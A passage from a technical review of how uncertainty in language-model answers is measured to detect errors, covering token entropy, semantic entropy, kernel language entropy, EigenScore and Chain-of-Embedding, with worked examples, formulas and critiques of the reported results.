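3. For a new answer, look up its mean entropy $\bar h$ and its maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ in the reference, and take the geometric mean of the two shares:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose 70% of the reference values are at or below 0.155, 72% are at or below 0.2, and 99% are at or below 2.15. The answer with the wrong name then scores $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.99} = 0.83$, and the mildly uncertain answer scores 0.72. Ranking them by the mean alone gave the opposite order. "Calibrated" here refers to fitting the reference distribution, so a score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of error.

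A label-free version pools the tokens of all answers, right and wrong, and reaches the same median AUROC. Even when Villani and colleagues replaced half of the reference with tokens from wrong answers, the median stayed at 0.653. They attribute this to the large overlap between the entropies of right and wrong answers. The formula also suggests that a rough reference is good enough, because the reference affects the ranking only through the relative weight it gives to the mean and the maximum. Applying $\hat F_0$ to the mean alone would leave the ranking unchanged, apart from ties, because $\hat F_0$ never decreases as entropy rises.

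#### The guarantee

The mathematical guarantee has two parts. One concerns the reference distribution: 185 right answers are enough to bring it within 0.1 of the true distribution everywhere, with 95% probability. The other concerns errors, which become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. For false alarms the bound is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right)$$

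where $m$ is the number of tokens, $\mu_0$ the mean token entropy of right answers, $\mu$ the higher mean entropy used to set the threshold, and $d$ the size of the vocabulary. The bound on missed errors has a similar term and one more that also shrinks exponentially.

The bound is too loose to be useful for short answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a threshold 0.25 nats above the mean for right answers, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 99% at ten tokens and falls to 5% at about 3,200. Typical answers in the experiments had 4 to 15 tokens, so Villani and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial answers made by drawing token entropies at random from the pooled data. Error rates were about 30–40% at ten tokens and below 0.1% at 1,000.

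The theorem's main assumption is that all the token entropies in an answer are independent draws from one distribution, and those artificial answers satisfy it by construction. Villani and colleagues found little correlation between neighbouring tokens in real answers. The median correlation was 0.061, and 80.5% of sequences were within the range expected from pure noise. However, for a ten-token answer that range runs from −0.62 to 0.62, so falling within it is weak evidence of independence.

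A more serious problem is the theorem's assumption that every token in a wrong answer comes from the distribution for wrong answers. A long answer with one wrong name doesn't fit this assumption, because nearly all its tokens look like those of a right answer. For both kinds of error to vanish, the theorem also requires wrong answers to reach entropies that right answers never reach. The guarantee is therefore weakest for long answers with one wrong name, which were the reason for adding the maximum.

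#### Eight benchmarks and ten models

The experiments covered ten instruction-tuned models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, and eight question sets on trivia, reading comprehension, biomedicine and elementary mathematics. Most of the 80 pairings of model and question set had 500 questions, and GPT models graded the answers. The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES, 0.652 for mean entropy and 0.562 for answer length. Within pairings, CES beat mean entropy by a median of 0.007, a statistically significant difference. CES scored higher than mean entropy for Falcon-7B on the mathematics set SVAMP (0.723 against 0.687) but lower for GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, another mathematics set (0.726 against 0.749).

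Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of summarising the entropies on the same 80 pairings and found that theirs ranked best. A gain of 0.007 is small enough that selecting the best of them could have produced much of it. They also tested each score on the answers that had supplied its reference, which is another reason to discount the gain.

The results are more encouraging when CES is compared with methods that need more computation. Its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, close to the best rank of 6.16, achieved by a method that compares ten sampled answers. CES also worked with the four OpenAI models, where only the top twenty log-probabilities were available. Its median AUROC was 0.669 on those models and 0.642 on the open models.

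Villani and colleagues also present direct evidence that shape matters. They pooled the token entropies of right and wrong answers separately and compared the two distributions. The difference was significant in 72 of the 80 pairings, and in all 80 after they subtracted each group's mean. This increase is odd, because subtracting the means removes a difference between the groups. Most token entropies are probably near zero, and subtracting two different means would move those two clusters apart, which the test would detect. So the result doesn't clearly separate the effect of shape from that of the mean.

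Their experiments also can't show whether entropy improves on token probability. They list mean entropy and perplexity as separate baselines, but the AUROCs are identical to three decimal places in all 80 pairings. Two different formulas are unlikely to produce that, so both sets of figures probably come from the same quantity.

### How much entropy adds to token probability

Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they tested maximum probability, perplexity and entropy as baselines for their chain-of-embedding scores. They averaged each baseline over the tokens of one greedily decoded answer. Srey and colleagues tested the same three kinds of baseline on other models and a wider range of question sets. The table shows average AUROCs.

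| Test | Maximum probability | Perplexity | Entropy | Lead of entropy over maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 65.0 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, reasoning | 54.6 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 0.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, knowledge | 54.5 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, understanding | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 0.6 |
| Srey and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 1.6 |
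| Srey and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 1.7 |
| Srey and colleagues, Ministral-8B | 65.1 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 0.9 |

Entropy did better than maximum probability fairly consistently. It did so in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and domain that Wang and colleagues tested, with differences from −1.1 to +2.1 points. On the seven question-answering sets that Srey and colleagues report in detail, it did better in 18 of 21 combinations, by as much as 4.2 points on one set of mathematics problems.

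With greedy decoding, perplexity uses the same token probabilities as maximum probability, but it takes logarithms before averaging, which gives the least likely tokens more weight. In the results of Wang and colleagues, that change accounts for about half of entropy's lead over maximum probability. The unchosen tokens can explain only the rest, which ranges from 0.1 points on knowledge to 0.7 on mathematics. For Ministral-8B, perplexity did better than entropy.

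The scores in the test by Wang and colleagues are all averages over tokens, so the test doesn't show how entropy compares with sequence probability, which Aichberger and colleagues found to work better than its length-normalised version. It supports only the narrower conclusion that entropy is slightly better than maximum probability when a system averages over tokens. Entropy doesn't help where maximum probability is close to useless. On knowledge questions with Llama-3-70B, both scored about 46, slightly worse than guessing.

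### Why the two measures move together

The forty-way spread suggests that entropy and maximum probability could often disagree. They have room to do so only when the distribution is fairly flat. For a given maximum above 0.5, entropy is lowest when one rival has all the remaining probability and highest when every other token shares it equally. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the possible ranges are:

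| Maximum probability | Lowest possible entropy | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Any distribution with a maximum probability of 0.99 has lower entropy than any distribution with a maximum of 0.95, however the remaining probability is spread. If most tokens in an answer are nearly certain, entropy and maximum probability can disagree only at the few uncertain positions, and averaging over the answer dilutes those disagreements.

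This probably explains much of why the measured lead is so small. Every model in the table is also instruction-tuned, which tends to make models overconfident and may add to the effect. Entropy might differ more in base models.

### When many wordings are acceptable

The main objection to token entropy is that, like token probability, it also reflects variety in wording. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.01 each could all begin sentences that name the Danube, and are unlikely to be the names of forty rivers. If they do, the entropy of 2.15 doesn't reflect doubt about the fact, whereas the 0.67 of a split between "Danube" and "Rhine" does. Maximum probability doesn't distinguish the two cases, and entropy wrongly ranks the first as more uncertain. Sensitivity to the number of alternatives, the supposed advantage of entropy, is therefore a weakness in free text.

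Srey and colleagues credit this objection to Kuhn and colleagues, who proposed semantic entropy as a remedy in 2023. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) similarly says that token entropy takes little compute but is calculated entirely in "token space". According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), averaging token entropy over an answer may not capture how much the possible responses differ in meaning.

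The objection doesn't show that maximum probability is better than entropy. On TriviaQA, where the answers are free text, entropy did better by 0.5 to 3.6 points for all three models that Srey and colleagues tested. But the objection does suggest a limit to what any calculation on one answer's token probabilities can achieve. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* explains that the uncertainty of the whole generation process depends on the full tree of possible continuations, and a single answer follows only one branch.

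## The view that uncertainty should be measured over meanings

Sampling several answers to the same question shows whether a model gives the same fact in different words or gives different facts, which a single answer can't show. If ten sampled answers all name the Danube, they differ only in wording, but if they name four different rivers, the model probably can't answer the question reliably. Semantic entropy, the central method on this view, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread across the groups. In its original tests, it predicted errors better than entropy over exact wordings, by a wide margin when the answers were full sentences. Later results are more mixed, and comparing samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

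### Entropy over whole answers

Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers. Summing over every possible answer is not feasible, but entropy is also the average negative log-probability of answers drawn from the model, so $N$ samples give an estimate:

$$H(p) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "It is Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1. If ten samples contain these answers 6, 3 and 1 times, the estimated entropy is their average negative log probability, (6 × 0.51 + 3 × 1.20 + 2.30) / 10, or 0.90 nats.

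Rare answers make the estimate noisy. One sampled answer with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.69 nats to an average over ten answers. Long answers also raise the estimate, so researchers often normalise each answer's log-probability by length before averaging.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalisation as an assumption that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. In their experiments, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, where some reference answers are long, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all are a word or a short phrase. The length-normalised score is no longer strictly an entropy, but it is the main baseline in the original tests of semantic entropy.

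Neither version distinguishes uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. If the model wrote "Rome" wherever it now writes "It is Paris", it would be unsure which city is the capital, but the predictive entropy would still be 0.90.

### Grouping answers that mean the same

Semantic entropy uses entailment to decide which answers mean the same. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to the question it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The algorithm has four steps:

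1. Sample several answers, usually ten, and record their probabilities.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. A separate entailment model checks both directions. If both hold, the answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and divide by the total so that the groups sum to one.
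4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c), \qquad P(c) \propto \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

In the example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" form one group with probability 0.9, and "Lyon" forms another with probability 0.1. The semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, compared with 0.90 nats over the exact strings. The 0.57-nat difference is uncertainty about phrasing. If "Rome" replaced "It is Paris", all three answers would have different meanings, and the semantic entropy would rise to 0.90 nats.

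The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead of the probabilities. Here it gives the same 0.33, because nine of the ten samples name Paris. The scores are coarse because ten answers allow only 42 combinations of group sizes. Many questions therefore get identical scores, and every question whose answers all agree gets exactly zero.

The formula has also changed since 2023. Kuhn and colleagues originally took the plain average of $-\log P(c)$ over the groups, which gives a group with one sample as much weight as a group with nine. This average would be 1.20 in the Paris example but only 0.69 for an even split between two cities, even though the even split reflects more uncertainty. The version above, which weights each group by its probability, comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.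 *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from established uncertainty measures for classifiers, giving it a theoretical basis that, according to the paper, the 2023 work lacked.

### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested pre-trained OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) exceeded 0.3. With the largest model, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on CoQA, only 0.026 and 0.014 higher than length-normalised entropy.

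The number of different meanings among a model's sampled answers helped predict whether its answer was right, even without probabilities. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, not far below semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

Farquhar and colleagues found a much larger gain. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of 400 test questions about trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and elementary mathematics. The models answered in full sentences without seeing any source passage. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

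| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

P(True) prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true, given the model's own sampled answers, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one.

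Part of the larger gain probably comes from answering in full sentences, which can be phrased in many more ways than the short answers typical of TriviaQA. But the 2024 experiments also used different models, a different formula and a different entailment model, so it is unclear how much the full sentences contributed.

Paragraphs need an extra step, because two good biographies of one person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The discrete semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim predicted which claims were false better than two methods that asked the model about the claim.

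Later comparisons with G-NLL, the probability of one greedy answer, have gone both ways, so the benefit of sampling and grouping is still unsettled.

### Errors in the grouping

The score depends on an entailment model that makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues used a small one, DeBERTa-large, and checked 300 of its judgements by hand for each question set. It was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical and DeBERTa-large's accuracy fell to 61%. Semantic entropy worked best at a temperature of 0.5, where the answers were varied but still sensible.

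Some mistakes come from forcing a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Because the date entails the year but not the reverse, the algorithm put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

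Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a degree of similarity. Each direction of a comparison scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the two scores are summed. Two paraphrases get a weight of 2, two different cities 0, and the date and the year 1.5. These weights define a graph in which the answers are the nodes. A standard operation called a heat kernel turns the graph into a matrix $K$ of similarities, which also reflects indirect links through other answers. After scaling so that its diagonal sums to one, the uncertainty score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, which is the Shannon entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

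$$\text{KLE} = -\text{Tr}(K \log K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Unrelated answers ($s=0$) score 0.69, the same as two equally likely groups under semantic entropy. Identical answers ($s=1$) score 0. If the date and the year had a similarity of 0.8, they would score 0.33.

Nikitin and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of kernel language entropy. If answers in the same group have full similarity and answers in different groups have none, the kernel's non-zero eigenvalues are the group probabilities. In the Paris example they are 0.9 and 0.1, which again gives an entropy of 0.33.

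Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods in 60 combinations of 12 models and five question sets, using ten samples per question. Kernel Language Entropy outperformed each of the other methods in most pairwise comparisons. The table shows AUROCs for the two largest models, averaged over the five question sets.

| Score | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.64 | 0.67 |
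| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For Llama, the improvement over semantic entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 across the five sets. For Falcon, the results ranged from a small loss on questions from Google searches to a gain of 0.11 on mathematics. Kernel Language Entropy doesn't need token probabilities, but Nikitin and colleagues recommend a version that includes them for models without instruction tuning.

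In the tests by Nikitin and colleagues, P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of the five question sets with Llama 2 70B, although it had trailed far behind on average in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. The two studies used the same sampling settings and largely the same models and question sets, but Nikitin and colleagues grouped answers with DeBERTa, while Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters. If this difference explains the reversal, the success of semantic entropy depends heavily on how well the answers are grouped. Kernel Language Entropy did well even with DeBERTa, the weaker model, which suggests that it tolerates errors in individual comparisons better.

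### The spread of hidden states

EigenScore removes the second model altogether. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, represent each sampled answer by the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer of the network. Their reasoning is that this vector holds a compressed version of the sentence's meaning, so answers with similar meanings should have similar vectors. For $K$ answers they compute a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and take the average logarithm of its eigenvalues:

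$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The constant $\alpha = 0.001$ prevents any eigenvalue from being zero. If all ten answers are identical, one eigenvalue is large and the other nine equal 0.001, so the score is very low. Varied answers produce more large eigenvalues and a higher score. If the vectors followed a normal distribution, the score would measure their differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of Shannon entropy. Ten vectors with thousands of dimensions each are far too few to check that assumption, so the link to entropy motivates the score more than it justifies it.

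Asked who the United States won its independence from, a model correctly answered "Britain", and its samples included "Britain", "England" and "Great Britain". Perplexity, length-normalised entropy and a measure of word overlap all flagged this answer as an error, while EigenScore indicated that the samples were consistent.

Chen and colleagues tested three pre-trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The AUROCs below are for LLaMA-7B and are multiplied by 100. For these results, they graded each answer by its similarity in meaning to a reference answer.

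| Question set | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.1 | 68.7 | 80.4 |
| SQuAD | 57.5 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 74.0 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| TriviaQA | 83.6 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

The advantage is large on CoQA and SQuAD, which have longer reference answers, and disappears on TriviaQA, where a single answer's perplexity is enough. This pattern fits the argument about wording. EigenScore also beat semantic entropy by 6 to 9 points on CoQA, but Chen and colleagues took the semantic entropy figures from another paper, which makes the comparison weak.

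Vectors from the middle layers worked clearly better than those from the early or final layers, and the last token's vector worked better than an average over all tokens.

### The cost of several answers

Sampling takes up most of the computation in all these methods. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant benefit from more than ten samples, and in a test of EigenScore on Natural Questions, accuracy levelled off after about 15. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 pairwise comparisons, and Kuhn and colleagues argue that each comparison takes less compute with DeBERTa than generating one token with the main model. That argument is weaker when a large model such as GPT-3.5 does the grouping. EigenScore adds only 0.06 seconds to generation time.

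Nikitin and colleagues reply that undetected errors in safety-critical work matter more than extra computation. That is reasonable for a medical question, but less so for a chatbot that answers millions of casual ones, particularly if the probability of a single answer measures uncertainty about as well.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of answers to two. The model first answers greedily. It then answers again, but whenever the new text becomes too similar to the first answer, the algorithm rejects the latest token and tries the next most likely one. If the model has learned the answer, it should be hard to divert. Asked for the capital of France, one model kept answering Paris in different words, including "(drumroll please)... Par-ee". Asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol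 after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections.

A classifier trained on TriviaQA computes an uncertainty score from the number and probability of the rejected tokens and four other features. Abdeen and colleagues report better detection than existing methods with much less computation. Unlike semantic entropy, their method requires labeled answers, so some of the improvement may come from the training. Semantic entropy probes, which estimate semantic entropy from hidden states without sampling at test time, also require training.

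### Calibration over meanings

Disagreement between samples is a useful signal only if the model's distribution over meanings is related to the truth. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence, which would be 0.9 in the Paris example. Calibration over meanings compares this confidence with how often the largest group is right.

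Pre-training does not explicitly target this property, but the researchers explain how it could arise. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model's largest group has an average share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting a little probability away from that group would lower the training loss, by about 0.02 nats per question in this case. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate, before it writes the first token, which meanings it is likely to produce. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They only partly prove that training makes these improvements, so the rest of the explanation relies on experiments.

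Those experiments cover more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained only to imitate good responses remained fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on human preferences did not. Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The explanation implies this result, because a model can't predict its final answer before working it out.

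This is good evidence that the spread of meanings in a base model's answers carries information about correctness. It is weaker evidence that semantic entropy works in practice, because most people use instruction-tuned models and the study tests the calibration of the largest group, not how well entropy ranks answers.

### Errors that every sample repeats

The main limit of comparing samples is that it misses errors the model repeats every time. In tests of EigenScore, LLaMA-7B correctly answered "electors" every time it was asked who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, but it also incorrectly answered "the Detroit Red Wings" every time it was asked which team has won the most Stanley Cups (the Montreal Canadiens have). Both answers received an EigenScore of −2.63, the lowest possible uncertainty for ten identical samples in these tests. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such errors by clipping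 extreme values in the hidden states during generation, but this improved EigenScore by only 0.6 to 1.2 points.

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could give a different answer. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct form of a protein and sometimes a different one. They do not aim to detect consistent errors, such as falsehoods learned from training data. This exclusion matters more when a larger share of errors is consistent, and that share varies with the task and may change as models improve.

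Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured the share of wrong answers for which all samples fell into one group, making semantic entropy zero. Across seven benchmarks, this share ranged from 39% on deliberately ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

The 99% may be too high, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors from a separate model) rather than by entailment. Two long answers that differ in only one figure can have very similar embeddings. Even so, a method that fails when a summary gets one number wrong is of little use for financial text.

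Token probabilities can help when the sampled answers agree in meaning. Pawar and colleagues propose a score called TopK, which averages token entropy over all the sampled answers and adds the variance of the answers' average log-probabilities. Among questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven benchmarks. Two other methods combine token probabilities with differences in meaning. CoCoA multiplies one answer's uncertainty, computed from its token probabilities, by that answer's average difference in meaning from the samples. Stacked trains a classifier on token features and semantic scores. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the seven benchmarks for two of the four models.

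| Method | Marked answers | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, discrete | no | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Von Neumann entropy of similarities | no | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| TopK | no | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| CoCoA, with sequence probability | no | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Stacked, with corrected semantic entropy | yes | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Semantic entropy performs close to chance here, far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Newer models that repeat themselves more, harder tasks, and grouping by embeddings could all contribute to the gap. The von Neumann entropy uses the same embeddings without grouping them and does noticeably better, which suggests that the grouping is part of the problem.

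The gain from combining signals is uncertain. Stacked led or tied for the lead in 11 of 26 combinations of model and benchmark, and came within 0.05 of the best method in 20. With GPT-5.4, however, it was no better on average than TopK, which needs no training. Each benchmark had 30 to 200 questions, and on every one the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's. On the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, response length was the strongest feature available to Stacked, so some of its success there may reflect answer format.

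CoCoA's design makes it weak at detecting consistent errors. If the samples all mean the same thing, their average difference is close to zero, and so is the product, however uncertain the individual tokens were. CoCoA did best on the ambiguous questions, where it led for all four models. Disagreement on these questions doesn't always indicate an error, since the number of jurors in a criminal trial can correctly be 6, 7, 12 or 15 depending on the jurisdiction.

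Some errors show up in neither signal. Depending on the benchmark, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers with a single group had a lower TopK score than the typical right answer. For these questions, the model gave the same wrong answer each time and assigned its tokens high probabilities.

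## The view that the path through the layers shows correctness without labels

The vectors inside the network might differ between right and wrong answers even when neither the sampled answers nor the token probabilities reveal an error. Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, follows a response's average hidden state from layer to layer and scores the shape of that path. It needs one response and no labeled answers. In the original experiments, it predicted correctness better than ten other label-free methods, by an average of 7 to 9 AUROC points (out of 100). The explanation of why it works is much weaker than the results. The more reliable of its two scores is also close to the average length of the steps between layers, a very simple measure.

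### One average vector for each layer

CoE averages the hidden states of a response's $T$ tokens separately at each layer, from the input layer 0 to the last layer $L$:

$$h_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_\ell^{t}$$

Here $z_\ell^{t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is now the average of these states over the whole response. The Chain-of-Embedding is the sequence $h_0 \to h_1 \to \dots \to h_L$. A 300-token response from a 32-layer model has 9,900 hidden states, and averaging reduces them to 33.

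CoE, which Wang and colleagues call "output-free", does not take the response's text or token probabilities as input. The model still has to generate the response, because CoE averages the hidden states of the response's tokens. The choice of words also affects the path, since $h_0$ is the average input vector of those tokens.

Because CoE averages hidden states across tokens, the step from $h_\ell$ to $h_{\ell+1}$ is the average of the vectors that layer added to each token's hidden state. If a layer moves one token by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0), the average doesn't move. If it moves both by (1, 0), the average also moves by (1, 0). CoE therefore measures the movement that tokens have in common and ignores where in the response it happened. If a calculation goes wrong only in its last line, the error affects each of the 33 averaged vectors only through that line's share of the tokens.

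### The length and angle of a step

Two numbers describe the step between neighbouring layers. One is the distance between the two states, and the other is the angle between them as seen from the origin:

$$M(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert_2 \qquad A(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \arccos\frac{h_{\ell+1}^{\top} h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert_2\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert_2}$$

The angle $A$ is measured at the origin between two successive embeddings, not between one step of the path and the next. A path can reverse direction completely and still have small values of $A$, as long as it stays far from the origin. Wang and colleagues use $A$ because the cosine between two embeddings is a common measure of similarity in meaning.

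Some responses start and end far apart, which makes their paths long whatever happens in between. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide each step by the same quantity measured directly from the first state to the last, and then average over the layers:

$$\text{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} \qquad \text{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}$$

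Neither average can fall below $1/L$, because no path is shorter than the direct one. Mag reaches this minimum when the path is a straight line that never doubles back, and grows as the path takes a longer detour.

### Two ways to combine them

Wang and colleagues found that right answers tended to have a larger Mag and a smaller Ang. Their first score, CoE-R, simply subtracts one from the other (the R refers to real numbers):

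$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)} - \frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

The second, CoE-C, uses complex numbers. It turns each step into an arrow whose length is $M$ and whose direction is $A$, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the average:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{\ell} M_\ell \cos A_\ell\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{\ell} M_\ell \sin A_\ell\Big)^2}$$

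where $M_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ are short for the length and angle of the step from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell+1$. Both are confidence scores, so higher is better.

A toy model with three layers and two-dimensional hidden states is enough to compute both. Suppose every path runs from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The distance between the endpoints is 2 and the angle between them is 63.4°. A detour through (3, 1) and (3, 3) has steps of length 2.24, 2 and 2.24, with angles of 18.4°, 26.6° and 18.4°. Its first and last steps point in exactly opposite directions, yet they have the same angle. CoE-R is

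$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2.24+2+2.24}{2} - \frac{18.4+26.6+18.4}{63.4}\right) = \frac{3.24-1}{3} = 0.75$$

For CoE-C, the cosine terms sum to 6.03 and the sine terms to 2.31, so the score is $\sqrt{6.03^2+2.31^2}/3 = 2.15$. The table compares the detour with a straight path and a third path that passes close to the origin.

| Path from (1, 0) to (1, 2) | Mean step length | Step angles | CoE-R | CoE-C |
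|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) | 0.67 | 27°, 18°, 18° | 0 | 0.67 |
| Detour, through (3, 1) and (3, 3) | 2.16 | 18°, 27°, 18° | 0.75 | 2.15 |
| Near the origin, through (0, 0.5) and (1, 1) | 1.08 | 90°, 45°, 18° | −0.27 | 0.94 |

The detour ranks first on both CoE-R and CoE-C. The path near the origin ranks below the straight path on CoE-R because its angles are large, but above it on CoE-C because its steps are longer.

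CoE-C is nearly the same as the mean step length on the first two paths, and this is true whenever the angles are similar. Arrows that point in almost the same direction add up to almost their full combined length. For small differences,

$$\text{CoE-C} \approx \overline{M}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

where $\overline{M}$ is the mean step length and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the angles in radians, counting longer steps more heavily. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10°, CoE-C is only 1.5% below the mean step length.

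This formula depends on the angles only through their differences. Adding 10° to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves CoE-C unchanged. That is awkward because the score should capture the tendency of wrong answers to have larger angles overall. Wang and colleagues argue that CoE-C falls as angles grow, but their argument changes one angle and holds the rest fixed.

The printed formula for CoE-C also does not divide step lengths by the distance between the endpoints. Doubling every coordinate of the straight path would leave CoE-R at 0 but raise CoE-C from 0.67 to 1.33. The algorithm in the paper's appendix divides each step length by the endpoint distance, which gives 0.33 for the straight path at either scale and 1.08 for the detour. The two versions can rank real answers differently because the endpoint distance varies from answer to answer. The appendix version is probably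 the intended one, since the reason for scaling applies equally to CoE-C and CoE-R.

### Why a right answer might take a detour

The idea came from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking ("system 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("system 2"). Wang and colleagues reason that people who answer correctly are more likely to have deliberated, and so followed a longer path of thought. They treat a language model's layers as stages of a similar path, because earlier research found that lower layers encode word forms and grammar and higher layers encode meaning. If the analogy holds, correct answers should follow a longer path from the first layer to the last.

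Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen2-7B, an instruction-tuned model, with one question set from each of four domains. Right answers had larger step lengths and smaller angles in all four. In a two-dimensional projection, the average path moved far from both its endpoints before returning, and it moved further for right answers. The distributions of individual right and wrong answers must overlap, although the paper describes them as not overlapping. Without overlap, a feature would have an AUROC of 100, and step length alone reached only 61 to 76 on the same model.

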